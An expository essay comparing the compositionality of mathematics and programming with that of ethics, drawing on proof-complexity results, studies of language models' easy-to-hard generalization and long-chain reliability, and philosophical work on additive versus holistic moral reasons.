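# Whether mathematics and programming are more compositional than ethics

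## What it means for a problem to be compositional, and why mathematics is contrasted with ethics

A problem is compositional, in the loosest sense, if anyone who can handle its parts can therefore handle the whole. Long division is compositional, and many people think most of mathematics and programming is too. On this view, a hard theorem or a large program is hard mainly because it takes many steps, each of which a competent student could do. Ethics is usually contrasted with these fields. Moral cases also have parts, such as a promise, an injury or a debt, but the same part can matter differently from one case to the next, and someone who judges simple cases well may not know how to judge a complicated one in which only the combination is new.

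The view that mathematics is compositional is old. In his *Discourse*, Descartes described the "long chains of simple and easy reasonings" by which geometers reach their hardest demonstrations. His rules of method likewise call for dividing each difficulty into as many parts as possible, starting with the simplest objects, and proceeding step by step. Geometers' chains of reasoning led him to imagine that all human knowledge might be connected in the same way. People who contrast mathematics with ethics accept his account of geometry but reject its extension to all knowledge.

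The contrast now has a practical side because of language models. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-fragment, which lets them write. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that compute each new fragment by weighing the earlier ones against one another. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training procedure that scores a model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

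Answers in a verifiable domain are easy to score because a mechanical procedure, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can check them. Moral verdicts have no such procedure, so anyone who wants good moral reasoning from AI systems has to hope that skill carries over from other domains. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of Carl Shulman's that relies on this: build several systems with different policies for forming beliefs, see which does best on checkable questions, and trust that one on the uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that in morality the starting intuitions may matter more than the reasoning. Scale AI found negligible correlation between scores on MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, and scores on popular benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt that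 skill carries over, but it doesn't show why the scores are unrelated.

In its strongest form, the premise is that every proof breaks down into inferences small enough to check without understanding the rest of the proof. Easy problems already use every kind of inference, and hard problems use the same kinds more often. A learner that makes each inference reliably therefore only has to make more of them, and should show easy-to-hard generalization, meaning good performance on hard cases after training only on easy ones. Ethics may involve just as few features, but practice on easy cases teaches what a feature counts for in those cases, and a new combination can change that. The learner then misjudges what the features count for in the hard case, however carefully it considers each one.

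### Four claims under one word

To multiply 7 × 49 by the school method, you first multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write the 3 and carry the 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28 and add the carried 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws this calculation as a graph, with the intermediate values as nodes and arrows from each value to those computed from it. The only operations are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, carrying, and joining digits. Larger numbers make the graph deeper (a longer path from question to answer) and wider (more values to hold at once), but they add no new kind of operation.

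The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the funniness of a remark to illustrate holism about reasons, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. When someone is deciding whether to make a funny remark at dinner, its humour may not count in its favour at all if the remark would also be offensive, rather than counting but being outweighed. The humour may count only if the audience is receptive, and it may count for more if the mood is unduly sombre. The case involves only a few features, so its length isn't what makes it hard.

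People who call arithmetic compositional and the dinner remark not may have any of four claims in mind:

- A checker can judge each part of an answer without looking at the rest (local checking).
- A problem gets harder because it has more parts (step-chaining).
- A solver can find the solution one part at a time.
- The verdict follows by a fixed rule from parts that each have their value independently of the others. Where the rule is simple summing, this is additivity.

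All four claims hold for multiplication. Even additivity holds, since 7 × 49 is 7 × 40 plus 7 × 9, and the 40 contributes 280 whatever the units digit is. Multiplication is therefore a poor guide to the rest of mathematics, where some of the claims can hold while others fail.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. The University of Colorado's notes *Chapter 8*, on an essay by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, include his example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar must try, on average, half of the 100<sup>10</sup> combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Pulling the handle checks a complete combination equally fast on either safe, but only the defective one also confirms each dial separately. A proof is partly like the defective safe,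 because a checker can confirm that a line follows from earlier lines, but not whether it is useful for reaching the theorem.

Additivity does not guarantee that a solution can be found part by part either. One task in *Faith and Fate* is to choose numbers from a sequence to get the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. In the sequence 4, 5, 4, a solver who starts with the largest number takes the 5 and can then add neither 4, while the two 4s total 8. The efficient method does work piecewise, by finding the best totals for shorter sequences, but someone first had to recognise that those were the right pieces.

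Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how difficulty relates to the number of parts in a problem on six sets of test questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, difficulty correlated with the number of reasoning steps at 0.49, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. Anyone can check a MATH solution line by line, but by this count, problems with more steps were not harder. The result depends on the measure, though, because difficulty on MATH did correlate with the length of the answer in characters, at 0.56.

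Counting parts is also awkward in principle, because the count depends on how the problem is represented. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) treats algebraic expressions as circuits and points out that equivalent expressions can have different circuits. For example, $a(b+c)$ needs two operations, while $ab+ac$ needs three. Choosing the representation can be most of the work of solving a problem.

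Ito and colleagues also give an exact form of the claim about verdicts. A function $T$ is compositional when

$$T(u_1 \circ u_2) = T(u_1) * T(u_2),$$

where $\circ$ joins two parts and $*$ is any computable way of combining their values. This is much weaker than additivity. In 7 + (3 − 2) the final 2 lowers the total, and in 7 − (3 − 2) it raises it, yet arithmetic remains perfectly rule-governed. A part whose contribution changes direction with its surroundings is therefore no proof that composition has failed. The same caution applies to the dinner remark. It tells against adding up contributions that each feature carries everywhere, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a reply from defenders of moral principles: a finite rule might still govern which features switch others on and off.

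### The simplest model of a chain

Step-chaining has a standard mathematical form. If a task takes $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the result, then the whole succeeds with probability $p^n$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this as a proposition about "a chosen decomposition", with the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$ for an error rate $\varepsilon = 1-p$. The numbers fall quickly:

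| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.606 |

The second row is the optimistic reading of the same formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for $H$, the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, and gets $H \approx \ln s / \ln p$. When $s$ is one half, a per-step reliability of 0.99 gives 69 steps and 0.999 gives 693. So a gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would hardly show on a test of short problems, allows a chain ten times as long. If hard mathematics problems differed from easy ones only in length, steady small improvements on easy steps would be enough to solve them.

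The model does not allow for repair. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the value of stable parts with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. Each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces when he puts them down, so he completes about 44 in a million attempts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, completes nine in ten of those, and loses little when interrupted. Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one. Course notes from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with the observation that his calculation is bogus, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. A lemma, a smaller result that a mathematician proves and checks once and then reuses, is a stable subassembly in this sense. If a solver could check every step and retry the failures, 500 steps at 0.99 would take about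 505 attempts on average, and the chance of success would no longer fall exponentially with length. So local checking, where a solver can use it, undermines the claim that length alone makes a problem hard. *LEAD* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about puzzles that are hard mainly because they are long, finding that language models must break the task into parts to perform stably.

Imperfect repair also helps. Dziri and colleagues analyse a chain in which a wrong intermediate state returns to a right one with probability at most $c$. The probability of success after $n$ steps then satisfies $s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$, so as the chain grows, its upper bound approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$ instead of zero. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a recovery rate $c$ of 0.04, that limit is 0.8. Dziri and colleagues expect recovery to be rare in tasks like multiplication,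 where a wrong intermediate number seldom leads to the right answer.

In real systems, $p$ also does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual steps dropped as the run went on, and it dropped further when the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier steps. Planted errors did not reduce the accuracy of models that wrote a chain of thought first, and the best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

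Longer practical tasks show a similar drift. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that one model succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, whereas $p^n$ predicted 33.0% from its score on short ones. Across all ten models tested, however, mean success rose slightly, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, which $p^n$ rules out if the tasks differ only in length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also reports results both above and below the $p^n$ curve.

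For mathematics, the formula's most serious omission is that it assumes somebody has already chosen the steps. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what to do and in what order) from execution, and they supply the plan so that they can measure execution alone. A mathematician facing an open problem has no such plan. If one of the 500 steps is an idea that a solver finds one time in a thousand, the success rate will be one in a thousand even if the solver performs the other 499 perfectly.

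### What a learner picks up

A domain can be compositional even if a learner doesn't pick up its structure. Multiplication is clearly compositional, but the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a learner can get that digit right without understanding the procedure. Dziri and colleagues tested a model on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one error in the working. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the products. Such failures don't show that arithmetic lacks compositional structure. Nor would a model's success on moral questions show that moral reasons combine additively, since the test cases might resemble the training cases.

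This matters when interpreting experiments on easy-to-hard generalization. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level subjects and general-knowledge trivia. Trivia doesn't require long chains of steps, so mastering steps cannot fully explain the result. If the premise holds, results should be best in mathematics. But *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) found that a model's problem-solving got worse when it went from easy training problems to hard test problems, and also when it went from hard training problems to easy test problems.

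Kordi and colleagues sorted each of their question sets into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Gains carried over best to neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes a model became worse on distant levels than it was before the training. Their models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned by imitating worked examples. RL may behave differently, since Sun and colleagues found that with RL, training on easy problems alone clearly beat training on hard problems alone.

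## What logic proves about checking, finding and shortening proofs

Logicians have studied proofs as mathematical objects for about a century, and their results support the idea that checking a proof breaks up into small, easy steps. Step-chaining assumes that a hard theorem takes a definite number of steps to prove, but the number depends on the proof system. The same theorem can have a one-page proof in one system and only proofs too long to write down in another.

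### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or a consequence of earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A program checks a line by comparing its shape with the shapes of the lines it cites, and doesn't need to know what A and B mean.

Engineers rely on this kind of local checking. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) recall in *Apply All, Prove Once* that early developers found bugs in their solvers long after release, because a solver that answered "unsatisfiable" gave almost no evidence for it. Since 2016, the main track of the annual SAT competition has required solvers to output a proof, which a separate program checks,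 so people can trust a checked result even if the solver has bugs.

Finding proofs is much harder than checking them. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence has a proof. (First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" ranges over objects but not over sets of objects.) A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it reaches a proof of the sentence, but if there isn't one it will run forever. It follows that no computable formula can turn the length of a theorem into an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If there were such a formula, the program could stop searching at the limit, and it would then be able to decide whether any sentence has a proof.

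A program can always determine whether a sentence has a proof of at most $n$ symbols, because there are finitely many candidates to check. But the problem is NP-complete (counting $n$ as part of the size of the input). This means that a proposed proof can be checked quickly, and that a quick method for solving the problem would also give quick methods for a huge range of others, including the one SAT solvers work on. For example, suppose we have a formula with fifty true-or-false variables, and our premises are that object $a$ is red and object $b$ is not. We want to prove that there are fifty objects, repeats allowed, that satisfy the formula when "variable 1 is true" means "the first object is red", and so on. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, a short proof names $a$ or $b$ for each variable and checks the result. If no setting does, there is no proof. A method that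 always found short proofs quickly would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

These results concern all sentences at once, so they don't show that any particular theorem is hard. For that, logicians need examples.

### The mutilated chessboard

The best-known example is a puzzle published by the philosopher Max Black in 1946, which psychologists have since used to study insight. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8×8 chessboard. They can't, because opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The same argument works for a board of any even size.

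The computer scientist John McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that this would be very difficult for programs. He wrote the puzzle's conditions as fifteen sentences of first-order logic, with predicates such as "a domino covers this square and the one to its right" and no predicate for colour. He could not see how to turn the counting argument into guidance for the proof methods of his day. He addressed the challenge partly to optimists who thought efficient general proof procedures would be enough to prove significant theorems.

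Resolution, one of those methods, still underlies many SAT solvers. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. From "$p$ or $q$" and "not $p$, or $r$" it derives "$q$ or $r$". To refute a set of claims, a solver keeps deriving clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. For the chessboard, the usual encoding has a variable for each position a domino could take, 112 of them on an 8×8 board. Its clauses require exactly one domino on each remaining square. Each resolution step is very simple, and if the clauses contradict one another, some series of steps reaches the empty clause.

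But the series has to be very long. Dantchev and Riis proved in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution* (2001) that every resolution refutation on a $2n \times 2n$ board has size at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive $c$ once $n$ is large. Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker exponential bound, with $\sqrt n$ in place of $n$, in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004).

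Dantchev and Riis treat a refutation as a game. An Adversary claims to have a tiling, and a Prover asks him about one domino position at a time. She may forget earlier answers, and she wins when the answers she remembers break one of the puzzle's rules. Each clause in the refutation corresponds to a set of answers she might remember at some point. No small region of the board is impossible to tile, so when the Prover examines one area, the Adversary can move the fault elsewhere. To pin down the fault, she has to remember a number of answers proportional to $n$. The Adversary also chooses many of his local patterns at random before the game begins, so any particular set of that many answers is exponentially unlikely to match his choices. To win against every set of choices, the Prover therefore needs exponentially many different sets of answers in her strategy.

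Counting colours avoids this search by dealing with the whole board at once. Each of the 32 squares of the more common colour must have at least one domino on it, which gives 32 inequalities. Each domino covers exactly one of these squares, so adding the inequalities shows that there are at least 32 dominoes. Each of the other 30 squares can have at most one domino on it, and adding those inequalities shows that there are at most 30 dominoes, a contradiction reached after about sixty additions.

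The argument needs both the colours and a language with addition. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, point out that programs struggle with the puzzle because the encoding has no colours, so they must find the colouring. Keeping only the "at least one" clauses for one colour and the "at most one" clauses for the other builds the colours into the encoding. According to Heule and colleagues, the resulting formula is still hard for resolution but becomes easy for cutting planes, a proof system that works with inequalities.

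Heule and colleagues also found a short argument that doesn't use colours. If two horizontal dominoes lie one above the other, two vertical dominoes can replace them and cover the same four squares. So if a tiling exists, one exists without that pattern, and the proof can rule the pattern out. After it rules out one more pattern in the same way, an ordinary solver can finish quickly. They noticed this argument while reading proofs that their experimental solver had generated. The argument requires a proof system called PR, which allows this sort of "without loss of generality" reasoning. They then translated their proofs into DRAT, the format that standard checkers accept.

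For the 20×20 board, the proofs have these lengths:

| Proof | Steps |
|---|---|
| Proof by Kissat, a standard SAT solver | over 65,000,000 |
| Pattern argument, translated into DRAT | 501,766 |
| Pattern argument in PR | 7,598 |

Bryant and colleagues report the Kissat figure. By the formula $p^n$ from the previous section, a solver that can't repair its mistakes needs an error rate of at most about one in 94 million to have an even chance of completing 65 million steps. For 7,598 steps, a rate of about one in 11,000 is enough. A learner that is excellent at resolution steps could therefore fail on a slightly larger board where a less reliable learner with a better argument would succeed.

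### Lemmas and what it costs to remove them

Mathematicians rarely solve a problem using only the concepts in its statement, and their lemmas are often about new ones. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen formalized the use of lemmas as the cut rule. If you can prove $A$ from the premises, and $B$ from the premises together with $A$, then you can prove $B$ from the premises alone. The lemma $A$ is "cut" from the result, and it need not resemble anything in $B$.

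Gentzen proved that first-order logic does not need cuts, the steps in which a proof uses a lemma. A mechanical procedure turns any proof with cuts into one without them, and every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the statement being proved, apart from the terms substituted for variables. This seems to strongly support step-chaining, since a patient reasoner could in principle prove any provable statement by taking it apart, even where a mathematician would use a lemma.

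Removing lemmas can make a proof much longer. If a proof uses a lemma twice, the version without lemmas has to prove it twice, and if the lemma's own proof uses another lemma twice, that second lemma is proved four times. Bryant and colleagues measured this growth on Mycielski graphs. The graph $M_k$ contains no triangles, but colouring its vertices so that neighbours differ takes at least $k$ colours. The proof that $k-1$ colours are too few considers each colour that one particular vertex could have, and in every case reduces the problem to $M_{k-1}$. Without shared lemmas the proof grows like $(k-1)!$. For $M_4$ both versions have 463 steps. For $M_8$ the proof has 248,343 steps with lemmas and 1,653,905 without.

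In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described far worse cases, families of theorems with short proofs whose length grows to a tower of exponentials when the cuts are removed. A tower of three twos, $2^{2^2}$, is 16. A tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five has nearly 20,000 digits. The tower gets taller from one theorem in a family to the next, so no fixed number of nested exponentials can bound the growth. Logicians call such growth non-elementary.

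George Boolos gave a single concrete example in his 1987 article *A Curious Inference*. Its premises define a function $f$ on the positive integers:

$$f(x,1)=2, \qquad f(1,y+1)=f(1,y)+2, \qquad f(x+1,y+1)=f(x,f(x+1,y)).$$

Two more premises concern a property $D$: the number 1 has it, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. The conclusion, that $f(5,5)$ has $D$, is easy to see because the premises give $D$ to every positive integer. The obvious derivation goes from 1 to $f(5,5)$ one number at a time. But $f(1,y)$ is $2y$, $f(2,y)$ is $2^y$, and $f(3,y)$ is a tower of $y$ twos. $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is vastly larger. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports Boolos's result that a cut-free first-order proof needs a number of steps comparable to $f(5,5)$.

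Second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of numbers, has a proof that fits on a few pages. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and the number after each of its members. A number is reachable if it belongs to every inductive set. For a given $x$, let $P_x$ be the set of $y$ for which $f(x,y)$ is reachable. The proof runs as follows.

1. $P_1$ is inductive, since $f(1,1)$ is 2 and each later value is just two more than the one before.
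2. If $P_x$ is inductive, so is $P_{x+1}$. It contains 1, because $f(x+1,1)$ is 2. If it contains $y$, then $f(x+1,y)$ is reachable and so belongs to every inductive set, including $P_x$. This means that $f(x,f(x+1,y))$ is reachable, and that number is $f(x+1,y+1)$.
3. Four uses of the previous step show that $P_5$ is inductive. So it contains 5, and $f(5,5)$ is reachable.
4. The numbers with property $D$ form an inductive set, so $f(5,5)$ has $D$.

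The length of this proof depends on the number 5, not on the size of $f(5,5)$. The hard step is defining $P_x$, because neither reachable numbers nor sets appear in the premises.

The short proof in this example needs a richer language than first-order logic, as well as lemmas. Ketland's *Boolos Curious Inference* (2022), which formalises that proof in fourteen lemmas, describes the shortest derivation in a standard first-order system, where cuts are available, as astronomically huge. This agrees with the bound for proofs without cuts. Removing cuts from a first-order proof lengthens it at most to a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the length of the original, and $f(5,5)$ is so large that even this height would be astronomical.

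### Pigeons, holes and new definitions

By the pigeonhole principle, $n+1$ pigeons can't occupy $n$ holes without two of them sharing. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every refutation of the principle's negation in the resolution proof system is exponentially long. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that short refutations exist in extended resolution, which also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones.

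Cook's proof makes the problem smaller. Suppose that $n+1$ pigeons did fit into $n$ holes. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, move it into the hole that the last pigeon has just left. Now $n$ pigeons fit into $n-1$ holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is absurd. In symbols, if $p_{i,j}$ means that pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$, the new variable for the smaller problem is

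$$q_{i,j} \leftrightarrow p_{i,j} \lor (p_{i,n} \land p_{n+1,j}).$$

Resolution alone can only work with individual placements of the original pigeons. It can't name the new arrangement, so it can't reuse the argument about that arrangement.

A lemma of this kind can also help a solver with other problems. Bryant and colleagues tested this on the problem of colouring the squares of an $n \times n$ board with $n$ colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart share a colour, which is impossible for $n$ = 8, 9 and 10. In such a colouring, every row, column and long diagonal would have to contain every colour, but solvers don't easily find the pigeonhole argument that shows this. The team proved it once as a lemma, in $\frac52 n^3$ steps, and applied it to every line. For $n=9$, the solver's time fell from 801 seconds to 0.26. For $n=10$, the solver had found no refutation after an hour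 without the lemma's results, but needed only 12.5 seconds with them. These times don't include the work of thinking of the lemma, which the researchers chose themselves.

New definitions also complicate local checking slightly. The clauses that define $q_{i,j}$ don't follow from the earlier ones, which never mention $q_{i,j}$. In DRAT, the checker has to confirm that adding them cannot make a satisfiable set of clauses unsatisfiable, which it does by examining every current clause that could conflict with them. This rule is not monotonic, because an additional clause elsewhere can make a previously acceptable step fail. The check still takes polynomial time, but it can depend on more than one line and the few lines it cites.

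### What a count of steps measures

Researchers who study the length of proofs build the dependence on a system into their notation. *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024) defines the size of a formula $\Gamma$ relative to a proof system $P$:

$$\operatorname{size}_P(\Gamma) = \min\{|\Pi| : \Pi \text{ is a } P\text{-proof of } \Gamma\}.$$

The same formulas can be easy to prove in one system and hard in another, so the number of steps a theorem needs depends on the language of the proof and the lemmas and definitions that language allows. The count isn't arbitrary, because roughly the same theorems need long proofs in any two systems whose proofs can be translated into each other in polynomial time. But someone who explains a theorem's difficulty by the length of its proof still has to say which system they mean. If they mean the system with the shortest proofs, much of the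 difficulty may lie in finding the definitions that make those proofs short.

These are worst-case results about weak systems, so they don't show how often ordinary theorems behave this way. Resolution doesn't allow definitions, mathematicians don't use it, and theorists chose the chessboard and pigeonhole problems because they expected them to be hard. Extended resolution does allow definitions, and nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs more than polynomially many steps in it. Every valid propositional formula might therefore have a reasonably short proof once definitions are available.

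Many programs nonetheless use the weak systems. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out, in discussing Boolos's example, that automated provers rest on calculi without cuts, so the cut-free bound is the relevant one in practice. In the 2018 SAT competition, no solver could handle the two largest chessboards within 5,000 seconds, though the larger was only 20×20. Even if short proofs always existed in a richer system, this would not provide a way to find them, and the NP-completeness result applies to rich systems too.

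For checking, a lemma is only another step, as a defender of step-chaining could reply. Cook's definition takes a few clauses for each new variable, and a finished proof with lemmas is still a chain of small steps, so local checking barely changes. For a solver, however, introducing a lemma differs from resolving two clauses. A program with a thousand clauses can list every possible resolution step, since there are at most about half a million pairs, but a cut may introduce any of infinitely many formulas. Designers of provers therefore avoid cuts, which also excludes the short proofs that depend on them.

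No current higher-order prover could solve Boolos's problem unaided. When Benzmüller and colleagues supplied two definitions, of an inductive set and of the sets $P_x$, the prover E found the necessary lemmas and completed the proof in 13.8 seconds, with 45 inferences. With the definitions combined into one, E took less than half a second. Choosing the definitions required insight, while the rest of the proof was routine enough for a machine in 2022. The formalisation by Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) still relies on a person to suggest one or two definitions.

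They think such definitions could be automated. When a problem defines a function by recursion, they suggest, a prover could routinely introduce the corresponding inductive sets and try to show that the function's values stay inside them. If this works, Boolos's insight would become a standard step for problems of that type, and a learner could pick it up from easy examples. But the prover would first have to recognise the type. The puzzle about a chessboard with two missing corners contains no recursive function, so this recipe wouldn't lead a prover to colour the squares.

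## How moral reasons combine: addition, interaction and holism

A rule of proof such as modus ponens works the same way whatever else a proof contains, so a student who learns it in short proofs can use it unchanged in long ones. Moral philosophers disagree about whether moral considerations work the same way. A promise is usually a reason to do what you promised, but it may count for less, or for nothing, if you made it under threat. On the simplest view, a promise always counts for the same amount, and adding up the considerations on each side gives the right verdict.

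### Adding up reasons

To write this view as a formula, list the features of an act that could matter morally, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the act has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each feature has a weight $w_i$, which is positive if the feature counts in favour of the act and negative if it counts against. The act is permissible if the sum

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

is greater than zero. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives the example of going to the dentist, where the features are a toothache and a bill. If the toothache weighs 5 and the bill −2, the total is 3, so you may go. Without the toothache it is −2, so you shouldn't.

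Under the model, you can assess each weight without knowing which other features are present, so adding feature $i$ to a case always changes $V$ by $w_i$. To find out whether a feature matters, a philosopher then needs just one pair of cases that differ only in that feature.

James Rachels used a pair of cases in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones. He concluded that if killing is usually worse than letting die, other factors must make it worse.

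### The additive fallacy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked this argument in *The additive fallacy* (1988). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises his reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Rachels finds one pair of cases in which killing is no worse than letting die, and concludes that the difference never matters in itself.
2. This follows only if a feature that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that vary it alone.
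3. That assumption depends on another, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its features.
4. But in a different pair, just as well matched, killing may seem far worse than letting die. The same reasoning would then prove that killing is worse in itself, which contradicts the first conclusion. So the reasoning is invalid.

Pairs like the one in step 4 are easy to find. Suppose a man could save a stranger's life by spending his life savings on an operation, but he keeps the money and the stranger dies. Now suppose the man will lose his savings unless a stranger dies, and he kills the stranger. In both cases a stranger dies and the man keeps his savings, but most people would judge the killing much worse. The cost to the man seems to give him some excuse for letting a stranger die but none for killing one. An additivist could answer that the killer also violates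 the victim's rights. But Smith violated his cousin's rights too, and Rachels didn't think this made Smith worse than Jones.

Kagan also asks why the features should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function. Multiplication would not by itself defeat Rachels's argument, because if no factor is ever zero, changing one factor always changes the product. The argument runs into trouble when a factor can be zero. If consent removes the wrong of a punch, a hard punch between consenting boxers is no more wrong than a light one. Someone who compared only those two punches could then conclude that force never matters.

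One pair of cases can't establish that a feature is always irrelevant. This leaves open how features combine, and in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes working out their interactions as a further task for moral theory.

### Changes in weight and changes in direction

Atomism about reasons is the view that a feature that counts for or against an act in one case counts the same way in every case. Holism is the view that a feature can be a reason in one case and no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, is also a particularist, someone who doubts that morality depends on principles. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, collects some of his examples. You normally have a reason to return a book to the person you borrowed it from, but not if that person stole it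 from a library. Pleasure is normally a reason for an act, but Little Joe's pleasure in squishing worms is a reason against his doing it.

Dancy distinguishes reasons from the features that affect them. An enabler makes another feature a reason, and a disabler stops it from being one. An intensifier makes a reason stronger, and an attenuator makes it weaker. The handout adds "flippers", which reverse a reason's direction.

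To see how these roles differ, suppose feature 1 has a weight of 4 by itself, and add a term $u\,x_1x_2$ to the sum. Feature 1 still contributes 4 when feature 2 is absent, but when feature 2 is present we can credit feature 1 with $4+u$.

| $u$ | Contribution of feature 1 when feature 2 is present | Role of feature 2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 6 | intensifier | Someone needs your help, and nobody else is around |
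| −3 | 1 | attenuator | Someone needs your help, but others are already helping |
| −4 | 0 | disabler | You made a promise, but under duress |
| −6 | −2 | flipper | An act would give you pleasure, but it is squishing worms |

With an enabler, feature 1 contributes nothing by itself and something when feature 2 is present.

Intensifiers and attenuators change only how much a reason counts, so someone who has learned that another person's need is a reason to help will still get its direction right when they appear in a new case. Disablers can cancel a reason and flippers can reverse it, so a learner who has never met them could be confident and completely wrong. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defines atomism more strictly, as the view that a reason keeps both its direction and its weight, so a single intensifier is enough to refute it.

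The extra term doesn't show which feature is the reason and which is the modifier. John Horty, who models reasons with default logic, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to, but together they may be a weaker one. These verdicts are equally consistent with the rain making the heat matter less and with the heat making the rain matter less. Dancy's distinction between reasons and modifiers is about what explains a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holism depends on this distinction. Without it, an atomist can say that the supposed reason and its conditions are parts of one larger reason.

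Many atomists say that the full reason is that you *freely* promised, or that you borrowed a book the lender *rightfully owns*, and that this larger reason counts in the same direction in every case. Dancy replies that the atomist will have to keep adding conditions until the reason includes every non-moral fact about the act, or so many that it is useless in deliberation. The handout questions this, because it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples.

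Dancy has also argued that moral reasons are probably holistic because other reasons are. Seeming to see something red is normally a reason to believe that something red is there. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same experience is a reason to believe that something blue is there. If this argument works, holism doesn't distinguish ethics from ordinary reasoning about evidence. It might still distinguish ethics from arithmetic, since according to the handout such reversals are much more controversial for our reasons to believe that 1 + 2 = 3.

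### Rules that allow for context

Even if holism is true, a rule may govern how context changes reasons. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge find one in Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their reading, the fact that an act would promote someone's happiness counts in its favour if doing so is consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Whether happiness provides a reason then depends on context, as holists claim, but a principle specifies exactly when it does.

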